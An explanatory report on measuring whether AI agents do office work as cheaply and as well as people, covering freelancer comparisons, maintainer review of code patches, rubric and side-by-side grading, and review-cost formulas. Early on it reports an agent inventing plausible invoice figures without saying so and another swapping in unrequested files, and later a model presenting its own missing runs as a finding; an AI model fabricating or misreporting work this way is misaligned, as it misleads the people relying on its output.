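*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* is one of the few studies in which people and agents did the same office tasks and the researchers recorded the cost, time and result. They hired three qualified freelancers through Upwork for each of the 16 tasks, which gave them 48 human records. Four agents also did every task, which added 64 records. Two were the commercial products ChatGPT Agent and Manus. The other two used OpenHands, an open-source agent program, one with GPT-4o and the other with Claude Sonnet 4. The tasks included designing a logo, matching invoices and fixing a software installation.

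| Worker | Average cost per task | Average score on the automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | $24.79 | 84.6% |
| OpenHands with GPT-4o | $0.94 | 34.5% |
| OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | $2.39 | 50.3% |
| ChatGPT Agent | not estimated | 51.1% |
| Manus | not estimated | 53.0% |

OpenHands cost 96.2% less than the freelancers when it ran on GPT-4o and 90.4% less when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4. These savings cover all 16 tasks, including those the agents failed. Dividing each cost by its score roughly corrects for this, giving $29.30 for the freelancers, $2.72 for GPT-4o and $4.75 for Claude Sonnet 4. Before the correction, the freelancers cost about 26 times as much as GPT-4o and 10 times as much as Claude Sonnet 4. After it, they cost about 11 and 6 times as much.

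Even that makes the agents look better than they are, because the checking program gave credit for intermediate steps, and a buyer can't use a half-finished reconciliation. The program also identified the wrong outputs for free, while a company would have to pay someone to find them.

Bad outputs could be hard to detect because some of them looked fine. In one task, workers had to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet. An agent that could not read the pictures made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without saying so. Another agent struggled to extract numbers from the company reports it had been given, so it searched the web and used different files. In the data analysis tasks, agents made calculation errors in 37.5% of cases. The freelancers sometimes did more than they were asked to do. Two of the three who designed a company web page made it work on phones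 and tablets as well, while every agent's page worked only on a laptop.

The time figures cover a different set of tasks from the cost figures. Over all tasks, agents needed 88.6% less time than people. An agent that gives up early looks fast, so the researchers also compared only the tasks that both sides completed, where agents needed 88.3% less time. The figures are close, so early failures evidently do not explain the agents' speed. The study also gives a range of 88.3% to 96.6% faster, but the upper figure is the reduction in the number of actions, such as clicks and commands. Neither time figure includes the time a client would spend checking the work.

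The freelancers could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of the human records involved AI. The $24.79 is therefore what a buyer would pay for freelance work as people now do it, not the price of work without AI. Most of the freelancers who used AI did so for a single step, such as getting ideas for a logo, and were 24.3% faster than those who used none. The others had AI do the whole task and were 17.7% slower because they spent their time reviewing and debugging its output. The researchers add that these workers tended to know less about the task.

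Based on the shares the study gives, the slower group has only about three records. Workers were also not randomly assigned to it, and people who know less about a task may well be slower with or without AI. The 17.7% is therefore weak evidence that automating a task slows people down, but it illustrates a labor cost that the $0.94 price leaves out.

The models are old by late 2026. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 a year later, and agents now complete much longer and harder tasks, so the scores in the table are a poor guide to what a current agent can do. The costs are also out of date, and they may have risen, because newer models may use far more tokens per task.

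### One average, many kinds of task

OpenAI, whose researchers hand a large part of their work to coding agents, published more recent success rates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Of the tasks it estimated would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

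The rates for particular kinds of work were much further apart. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

Suppose a company gives its agents equal numbers of these two kinds of task, and each attempt costs $10. The average success rate is 52%, so a success seems to cost about $19. In fact a success costs under $13 in monitoring and $40 in writing the serving code. If a person charges $30 for either task, the average suggests that the company should use AI for both, while the separate figures favor the person for the code. (Dividing by the success rate also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. If the agent simply cannot do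 three quarters of the coding tasks, paying for more attempts won't help.)

An average can also rise without any improvement in the agents. If the company shifts its mix so that monitoring makes up three quarters of the tasks, the success rate rises from 52% to 65.5%. OpenAI warns that its own data may reflect a similar effect, because researchers may have changed what they delegated between March and October. Learning what to delegate is valuable, but it would not raise the success rate for a company that needs the whole range of work done.

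The success rate also depends on how success is defined. OpenAI's earlier September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and its charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out could bias the rate in either direction, depending on how many were failures. The charts also counted tasks in which a person had stepped in, which happened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the preceding six months. Researchers are paid for the time they spend correcting an agent, so that time belongs on the AI side of the comparison.

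OpenAI has also published what the agents' usage would cost at list prices. In October, it was $2,400 a day for the median researcher, 62% more than in September, and $23,000 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile. OpenAI does not pay list price for its own models, so its real cost is different. An outside company would pay closer to these amounts, but it couldn't calculate a price per task from them because the report does not match spending to results. Dividing $2,400 by the 5.7 agent-workdays would not give a reliable hourly price either, because the first number is a median and the second is an average, which the heaviest users push far above what a typical researcher uses.

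The same report can suggest an enormous gain or hardly any, depending on the unit of output. In a LessWrong comment in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) reads the report's charts as showing about ten times as many tokens as in July and roughly an eightfold rise in lines of code per contributor, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. At constant token prices, the AI cost per experiment would have risen nearly tenfold. The agents may have made each experiment better or done useful work that doesn't show up as an experiment, but we can't tell from the number of experiments alone.

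OpenAI's researchers value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. The question was hypothetical and the respondents were not spending their own money, so the answer can't replace a measured cost. In interviews, some researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' judgment. A success rate on delegated tasks may not capture these problems.

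### What a published claim should disclose

A reader can check a cost comparison only if its publisher states:

- what the unit is, and whether the average weights tasks equally or by the time they take a person;
- who chose the tasks, what they chose them from and what they left out;
- what instructions, files and access each side received, and who spent time preparing them;
- whether the human cost is a wage, an all-in cost or a freelance price, how skilled the workers were and whether they used AI;
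- which model and agent software did the work, and when;
- whether the AI cost includes tools, failed runs, set-up and integration, and how many tasks share the fixed costs;
- who or what judged success, how uncertain cases counted and how often a person stepped in;
- whether the cost and time figures cover every attempt or only the successful ones;
- the results for each kind of task, with the number of attempts behind them.

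## Judging whether the outputs are equally good

To judge whether a person and an AI system did the same tasks equally well, a buyer can run automatic tests, check each output against a list of requirements, ask experts to compare the two versions, see whether a client accepts the work, or wait to see the consequences of using it.

Some of these methods show only that an output meets a minimum standard. A batch of invoices meets it if every line is matched to the right order and delivery and the company learns of every discrepancy. The AI's batch and the worker's may both meet the standard, but the worker's is better if it also comes with the note about the supplier that keeps overcharging. Two outputs can also be equally good but unusable, if the worker's falls below the standard and the AI's is just as poor.

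To calculate cost per usable result, you only need to know whether each output meets a minimum standard. But anyone who claims that AI does the same work for less has to show that the outputs are equally good, or put a price on the difference.

### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests are the cheapest method. A program can check thousands of outputs overnight and applies the same standard to each, but it checks only the things its author thought to test.

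SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a change to the code), and a program runs tests to see whether the patch solves the problem. In the projects themselves, a contributor submits a patch as a pull request, and a maintainer, one of the people in charge of the code, decides whether to merge it.

METR (2026) studied how often maintainers would merge patches that pass the tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, which came from five models and covered 95 of the problems. Without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each pull request, they either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

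The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, compared with 35 points without it, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted figure is better for comparing AI with people, because both then face the same reviewers, but a company that wants to know how many AI patches will get through review needs the unadjusted one.

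Some of the maintainers' objections were much more serious than others. Wordy code or code that ignores the project's conventions is usually quick to fix, but a patch might also break other code or fail to solve the problem. An acceptance rate counts all rejections equally, so it can miss improvements. The rate hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, even though poor code quality was now the only problem with many patches that would have failed the tests before.

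One cannot correct other test scores by subtracting these 24 points. The agents had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and METR expects better instructions to solve many of the problems. But the maintainers also did not require the patches to include their own tests, which favored the AI. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but when METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still warns that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole.

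Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request may be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. This was rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and they found a valid patch for only one of those problems. But the sample came from SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for unfair tests, so tests may reject good work more often elsewhere.

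### Checking against a list

A rubric is a list of requirements that a grader checks one by one. It works well if the requirements are facts. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. An AI grader checks each answer against a list of facts, which Brand and Burnham find reasonable because the items are fairly objective.

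Rubrics work less well for design. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports first trying detailed rubrics for freelance projects and finding that an output could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards. A client who orders a logo can specify the colors and file format, but not everything that would make the logo look amateurish.

A rubric score is also easy to misread as a share of the work done. Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, six models were given 11 realistic tasks, and the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts this as failure, because Epoch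 would have rejected an employee's work of that quality or sent it back for revision.

The missing 35% may also contain the hardest parts. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. On a rubric with twenty equal items, a mistake like that might lower the score by 5 percentage points, yet it could make the whole experiment misleading.

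*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models. None met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps a test hard, but it also means the score understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do. If Epoch kept removing such tasks, AI could still fail the test long after it had taken over most of the routine work.

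### Comparing two outputs side by side

Experts can compare the human and AI versions side by side and choose the better one, without having to list every requirement. The human version shows them what was possible, including things nobody thought to ask for. The experts should not know which version is which, since someone who expects AI to do badly may look harder for its mistakes.

Whether ties count can change the result. Brand and Burnham report that in February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its GDPval comparisons with human work and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 won 50% and tied 21%. The Pro version leads by ten percentage points if only wins count, and by three if ties count too. They prefer to include ties because some tasks leave little room to improve on the human output. Including ties makes sense for a cost comparison, since a buyer who pays $2 instead of $60 doesn't need the cheaper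 output to be better.

But a tie may only mean the grader could not find a difference. Two invoice batches look the same to an expert who doesn't open the contracts, even if one has the wrong payment terms. Brand and Burnham also note that little is known about how much graders think like a customer with money at stake and how much they go by appearance.

Graders often disagree, and for different reasons. If one of them has overlooked something, a majority vote helps. When three graders are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A vote does not help if all three make the same mistake, for example because they all trust a confidently written and well-formatted memo. If they disagree about taste, there may be no mistake to correct. When two graders like an advertisement and one does not, real customers may be divided as well,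 and the seller would want to know that.

Before blaming an AI system for a low score, readers also need to know how human work scores under the same procedure. The maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of the human patches, so an AI system that did exactly as well as people would have scored 68%. Without the human patches for comparison, a reader could have mistaken that score for a serious weakness.

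### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index gets closer to a client's decision than most tests. Its 240 projects include animation, architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. Most come from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. Each project consists of the written brief, the files needed and the freelancer's finished work. Based on the freelancers' reports, the median time per project was 11.5 hours and the median cost was $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $632.60.

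An AI agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people then compare it with the freelancer's and put it in one of three categories:

1. It does not satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's work, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the conditions for category 2 and is better overall.

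The automation rate is the share of projects that a majority puts in category 2 or 3. The scale combines two tests: whether the AI's work meets the minimum standard and whether it equals the freelancer's. An AI version that satisfies the brief slightly less well than the freelancer's belongs in category 1 under the first condition, even if the client would have accepted and paid for it. The automation rate may therefore leave out some usable results.

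In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%.

| Agent | Automation rate | Elo score (human work = 1,000) | Value of the completed projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 509 | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 468 | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 441 | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 436 | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 454 | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 411 | $210 |

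All the projects together were worth $143,991, so Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of the work by value.

By February 2026, the top score was about 4%, according to Brand and Burnham. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

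Part of the rise could come from changes to the test setup. Brand and Burnham report that in the first tests each agent had one hour in total and little of the relevant software. The researchers later added software and allowed much more time. But the best score was still around 4% after those changes, so they can explain little of the later increase.

Mazeika and colleagues cite a 94.4% agreement rate between graders as a sign that the judgments are reliable. With so few successes, though, graders could agree that often by chance. Two people who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would agree 94.2% of the time. If they each accepted 41% at random, they would agree only about 52% of the time, so a 94.4% agreement rate would be much stronger evidence of reliability. Graders may no longer agree that often, because Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became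 more complex.

Wrongly accepted projects were also a risk because the scores were so low. If graders had mistakenly passed 2.5% of the bad outputs, that alone could have produced Manus's score, so the researchers rechecked every success. Errors at that rate could not explain a score of 41.3%.

The graders could see a professional's finished version of the same project, and each judgment took them 11.4 minutes on average. A client who buys only the AI version has no such reference when checking, for example, whether a floor plan matches the sketch.

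The index also has its own measure of cost, "autoflation", which is the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls if the buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $900 when people do them, and an AI agent completes the first two for $10 each. The total falls from $1,200 to $920, or by 23%, although the agent has completed two thirds of the projects. This treats failures sensibly, since the buyer still pays a person for the third project. But it leaves out the cost of the failed attempt and of checking which attempts failed. If the failed attempt also cost $10 and checking cost $20 a project, the total would be $990 and the saving would be 17.5%.

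### Why a ranking is not enough

The Elo scores in the table come from a separate exercise in which graders saw two AI versions of a project and chose the one closer to success. Elo is a rating system best known from chess. If p is the probability that graders prefer A to B, the difference between their scores is

400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A lead of 400 points in Elo score means odds of 10 to 1 of winning a comparison. Manus's 98-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro gives it odds of about 1.8 to 1, but a client could have used almost nothing from either. The ranking also depends on the measure. ChatGPT agent is third by Elo score but fifth by automation rate, probably because its failures came closer to success than those of some rivals.

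How often graders prefer one output to another doesn't measure how many dollars the difference is worth. Suppose graders prefer a worker's invoice batches to an AI agent's 90% of the time because the worker's columns line up. That preference rate corresponds to a lead of 382 Elo points, but the company could fix the agent's columns for $1.

A second agent formats its batches perfectly. In nine batches out of ten, its work is as good as the worker's, and graders pick each version half the time. In the tenth, it pays the wrong supplier, which costs $400 to sort out, and the graders always notice and prefer the worker's version. Overall, they prefer the worker's version 55% of the time (10% from the batches with the mistake, plus half of the remaining 90%). The mistakes cost the company an average of $40 a batch, so the second agent is far more expensive to use than the first, even though it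 ranks much closer to the worker.

### What a rejected output is worth

Claude Fable 5.2 failed on 58.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, but some of the failed work still has value. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of the 2025 outputs, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, damaged files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. (One output could have several problems.) One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes, which leaves nearly all the work to do. Other agents built working web games with amateurish graphics, which a designer could replace while keeping the rest of the game.

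Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for such a game. An AI agent produces a rejected version for $20, and the freelancer would bring it up to standard for $200. The client pays $220 and saves $380, even though the project adds nothing to the automation rate. The same holds for code. METR's maintainers estimated how far each patch had progressed toward being mergeable, and a patch at 80% may save a developer time even if the maintainer rejects it.

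A rejected output can also be worth less than nothing. If the freelancer spends an hour trying to understand the AI's code and then starts over, the client would have been better off without it. Hong and colleagues say that a person has to find and fix each mistake before Epoch can use the AI's work. The automation rate doesn't measure how long that takes, so it can't be used to calculate the value of the failures.

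### Why capable models are harder to judge

As AI systems improve, they solve nearly all the tasks in older tests. In January 2026, METR (2026) had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do. If two agents both succeed at almost everything, the test can't show which is better or how much harder the work could get before they fail.

For METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues therefore added new tasks. METR estimates that some of these would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The longer a task is, the more it costs to have a skilled person do it for comparison.

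High reliability is even harder to measure. METR explains that finding the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take many more tasks, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. If one task in a hundred has a broken answer key, a perfect agent would score 99%, the same as an agent that fails one task in a hundred on a test without faults. A company that uses an agent to pay invoices may most need to know whether the agent fails 1% of the time.

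METR also added open-ended tasks, which people have to judge. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America gives a reason why models may be weaker on such tasks. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. This is easiest when a program can check the answer, so models tend to get most of their practice on that kind of work. A company therefore can't assume that a model with an excellent coding score writes equally good legal memos.

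A different problem, according to Brand and Burnham, is that the tasks in tests of office work are too tidy. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the agent all the information it needs and little else, and nobody answers its questions or comments on a draft. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files, but the work is still separate from a company's policies and plans. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that requires interacting with the client or a team. Brand and Burnham expect that even agents with very high scores would change jobs more than replace them, with people spending less time on the work itself and more on delegating and checking it.

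### Choosing a method

If quality is easy to see, a company can rely mainly on automatic tests, but people should review a sample of the outputs that pass. For the invoices, a program can check every total, and a colleague can review 50 of the batches that balance. If 40 of them are usable, the acceptance rate among passing batches is about 80%, give or take 11 points, which is precise enough to show whether many unusable batches pass the tests. The company should repeat this review when it changes models, because a new model may make mistakes that the old tests don't catch.

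Work that takes an expert a long time to judge, such as a legal memo, calls for a smaller sample and better questions. The company can mix AI and human memos at random, remove the names and ask each reviewer whether the memo is usable as it stands, what is wrong with it and how many minutes it would take to fix. The company can convert those minutes into a cost, which it can't do with a reviewer's preference. At least two people should review some of the memos independently, so that the company knows how much they disagree. The best reviewer is often the person who will use the result. When Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to automate parts of his own job, he counted a task as complete only if he would want to use the output in practice.

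Some work has consequences that take months to appear, and published tests seldom cover it. The Remote Labor Index, for example, excludes projects whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. A company can run its own test by assigning work at random to the AI or to a person and recording what happens later. Without random assignment, the AI may get the easier cases and so appear to cause fewer problems.

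Such a test may take too long, though. Suppose the worker makes a costly mistake in 2% of batches and the AI in 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the company would need about 1,140 batches from each. At 100 batches a month, split equally between them, that takes almost two years, and by then the company will probably have replaced the model. It can get an earlier answer by paying an auditor to redo a few dozen batches from the original documents, including the contracts. The auditor will find wrong payment terms long before a supplier complains, but will miss harms that don't show up in the documents, and a few dozen batches are too few to tell 2% from 4%. If a single mistake could be very expensive, the company may have to keep a person on the work until it has better evidence.

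## Counting errors and the cost of checking

If only 70% of an AI system's invoice batches are usable, a $2 run does not buy a usable batch. The simplest correction is to divide the cost of an attempt by the success rate. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, write this as

v = C / R

C is the expected cost of one attempt at a problem, and R is the probability that the attempt gives a correct answer. A buyer needs 1/R attempts on average to get one correct answer, so the expected cost of a correct answer is C/R. If each attempt costs $2 and R is 70%, that is 1.43 attempts, or $2.86. If the model can never solve the problem, R is zero and the expected cost is infinite.

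Erol and colleagues also let the buyer hire a human expert, whom they assume to be almost always right. For each problem, the buyer uses the model or the expert, whichever is cheaper. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a buyer with access to GPT-4o and an expert would pay an average of $14.01 a problem. Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini, a later OpenAI model, would lower the average to $2.03.

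The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened in earlier ones. It also assumes that the buyer recognizes a correct answer immediately and for free, which can make guessing look cheap. Erol and colleagues showed this on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. When they had a small model pick answers at random, each correct answer cost about two hundredths of a cent, compared with $8.07 for the best of the real models with an expert as backup. Guessing takes about four tries per question, and the calculation assumes that someone stops the model once it is right. If each check cost $5, checking would cost $20 per correct answer for the guessing model and $6.67 for a model that was right three times out of four.

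Erol and colleagues explain how to add the cost of checking and the losses from failures, such as a misbooked airline ticket, but they leave both out of their main results. For the invoices, these costs make up most of the total cost.

### The full cost of an invoice batch

Suppose a colleague reviews each AI batch before the company uses it. If the review finds a mistake, the worker redoes the batch from scratch. If the review misses it, the company pays for the damage later. The expected cost of a batch is

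C = a + r + (1 − p)·[d·h + (1 − d)·L]

with these values:

- a = $2, the cost of the AI attempt;
- r = $12, the cost of a 12-minute review;
- p = 0.7, the probability that the AI's batch is right;
- d = 0.9, the probability that the review catches a wrong batch;
- h = $60, the cost of having the worker redo it;
- L = $200, the average damage from an escaped error.

The sum is easier to follow for 100 batches.

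| | Batches | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI runs | 100 | $2 | $200 |
| Reviews | 100 | $12 | $1,200 |
| Batches the worker redoes | 27 | $60 | $1,620 |
| Escaped errors | 3 | $200 | $600 |
| All costs | | | $3,620 |

That is $36.20 a batch. The company eventually accepts all 100 batches, including the three with unnoticed mistakes, so this is also the cost per usable result.

The worker makes mistakes too. If 5% of the worker's batches contain an error that costs $200, the human cost is $60 + 0.05 × $200 = $70. The adjusted ratio of AI cost to human cost is therefore $36.20 to $70, or about one half, compared with a naive ratio of one thirtieth. AI is still cheaper, but the company saves 48% rather than 97%.

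The AI run accounts for less than 6% of the $36.20, so even a free model would hardly lower the total. The success rate matters much more. Each extra percentage point saves 74 cents, because a wrong batch costs $74 on average in redone work and damage. A company can use this figure to choose between models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in a September 2026 article on GPT-6.1 Sol that its own set of tests cost $3.26 per task with GPT-6 Astra and $0.72 with GPT-6.1 Sol. If each model cost the same per batch of invoices as per test task, Astra would be worth the extra $2.54 if it got at least 3.5 percentage points more of the batches right.

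The $2 covers only the run itself. Unfinished runs, setup and written instructions can raise the cost of an attempt to $10, which would bring the total to $44.20, or 63% of the human cost.

The formula also assumes that the worker redoes every rejected batch correctly, although the same worker normally gets 5% of batches wrong, and that the reviewer never rejects a good batch. Suppose instead that the reviewer rejects one good batch in ten and the worker makes the usual mistakes when redoing batches. The worker then redoes 34 batches out of 100 and gets 1.7 of them wrong, which raises the cost from $36.20 to $43.80. But if the worker can repair a bad batch in twenty minutes, h is $20 and the original cost falls from $36.20 to $25.40.

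### When review stops paying

Without any review, a wrong batch always does its damage and the cost is a + (1 − p)·L. In the example that comes to $62, so the $12 review saves almost $26. The saving shrinks as the AI improves. A review costs r every time, and it pays off only when the batch is wrong and the reviewer notices, in which case the company pays h and avoids L. Review is therefore worth its cost only if

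1 − p > r / [d·(L − h)]

For the invoices, the right-hand side is 12 / (0.9 × 140), or about 9.5%. If fewer than 9.5% of batches are wrong, the company saves money by not looking at them. The worker's error rate of 5% is below that limit, which explains why the company does not pay anyone to review the worker. (If redoing a batch costs more than the error would, review never pays.)

The limit applies to each kind of batch separately. Suppose 28 of the 30 wrong batches are among the 40 that include a foreign supplier. The other 60 have an error rate of 3.3%, so the company should review only the 40, which lowers its average cost from $36.20 to $31.52.

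The 9.5% figure also depends on a fixed 12-minute review, although a reviewer can take a quick look instead. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* assumes that each additional bit of effort finds fewer errors than the one before. One of its formulas for the share of errors found is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the effort and α is the reviewer's skill at finding errors. Under this formula, if a 12-minute review finds 90% of the wrong batches, a review of about five minutes finds 63%. When a tenth of the batches are wrong, the shorter review brings the total cost to $18.36 a batch, compared with $21.40 for the full review and $22 for none. If the length can be adjusted in this way, some review reduces the total cost whenever the error rate is above 3.7%.

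Rare but very large losses lower the limit further. Suppose that one escaped error in 100 costs $50,000, because the company pays a fraudulent invoice, and the other 99 cost $200 each. The average damage L rises from $200 to $698, and a 12-minute review is now worth its cost until the error rate falls to 2.1%. At the original success rate, an AI batch costs $51.14. If the worker would fall for the same fraud as often as the AI, the human cost rises to $94.90, and the AI batch still costs about half as much. If the worker would always recognize the fraud, the human cost stays at $70, and the AI batch costs 73% as much.

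The company could hardly tell from its own records which of these is true. A $50,000 loss would happen about once in 3,300 batches, so at 100 batches a month the company would have a 70% chance of seeing none in the first year. It therefore has to estimate such losses from similar cases or from what the agent has permission to do. Limiting how much the agent can pay out without approval may help more than a better estimate.

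### GDPval with review and rework

OpenAI's GDPval applies a similar calculation to real office work. Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 well-paid, mostly computer-based occupations from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of American GDP. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks, and about five people reviewed each one. The published results come from 220 of these tasks. Half of the 220 take a professional five hours or more, and the longest takes 100 hours.

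A grader from the same occupation saw the request, the files and two or more unlabeled outputs, and ranked the outputs. This took over an hour on average. Each model did every task three times, and three graders judged each output. The blinding was imperfect because the models had recognizable habits. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, for instance, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Pairs of human graders agreed 71% of the time.

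If an expert tries the model once and redoes the task when the output isn't good enough, the expected cost of a task is a + r + (1 − w)·h, where w is the model's win rate. This is the invoice formula with d = 1, meaning that review catches every error. In another version, the expert keeps asking the model for new outputs until one is good enough.

| Model | Win rate | Times cheaper, AI bill only | Times cheaper, one attempt | Times cheaper, repeated attempts |
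|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

The time savings shrink in the same way. GPT-5 produced its output 90 times faster than the expert, but when review and rework were included, it was 1.12 times faster with one attempt and 1.39 times faster with repeated attempts.

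Repeated attempts save money with GPT-5 but lose money with GPT-4o because each attempt needs an $86 review. A new attempt costs about $87 in total and has a probability w of saving the $361 that the expert's own work would cost, so it is worthwhile only if w is above 24%. GPT-4o's w is well below that.

The figure of 1.63 assumes that GPT-5 is equally likely to win on every task and every attempt. If it won 78% of the time on half the tasks and never on the others, the average would still be 39%, but the expert would keep reviewing bad outputs forever on the tasks it never won. Patwardhan and colleagues point out a bias in the other direction, since a real expert would improve the instructions after a bad output and review the next one faster.

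A larger bias comes from assuming that every output that did not win must be redone. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing outputs, only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% they judged GPT-5's version to be the better one. If only the bad and catastrophic outputs need redoing, the share to redo falls from 61% of all outputs to 18%, and the cost per task falls to about $151, which makes GPT-5 2.4 times cheaper than the expert. This is closer to the cost per usable result, though many of the outputs counted as usable are worse than the expert's.

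Assuming that reviewers catch every error favors the AI most. Roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures were catastrophic, which is at most 1.8% of all its outputs. If reviewers missed a tenth of those, one would get through in about 550 tasks. GPT-5 saves $54 a task in the original calculation, so a single catastrophe that cost more than about $30,000 would cancel the savings from all 550, unless experts working alone make such mistakes too.

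Scores have risen a lot since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported in April that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons, against 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI may not have published a figure for its newest models; EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that the company had reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, on which GPT-6.1 Sol scored five points higher than a model released a week earlier.

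At 84.9%, with the review time from 2025 and an AI bill of a few dollars, a task costs about $144, which makes the AI 2.5 times cheaper than the expert. Review now accounts for 60% of the cost. As long as an expert spends $86 on each output, even a perfect model can be at most 4.2 times cheaper. To save more, the company has to review faster or review fewer outputs. If the reviewer catches 90% of bad outputs, dropping the review would save money overall when a bad output does less than about $1,000 of damage, which may be true of a slide deck but probably not of a contract.

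The AI can do some of the checking. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and look at them before submitting, the share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. The longer instructions raised its win rate by five percentage points. By the cost formula, that increase is worth $18 a task, far more than the additional tokens would cost.

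All of these figures come from tasks with complete instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse. An office worker would often have to find the missing context or write longer instructions, so a should include the cost of that time.

### How many errors reviewers find

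The invoice example assumes that a 12-minute review catches 90% of wrong batches, which may be optimistic. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

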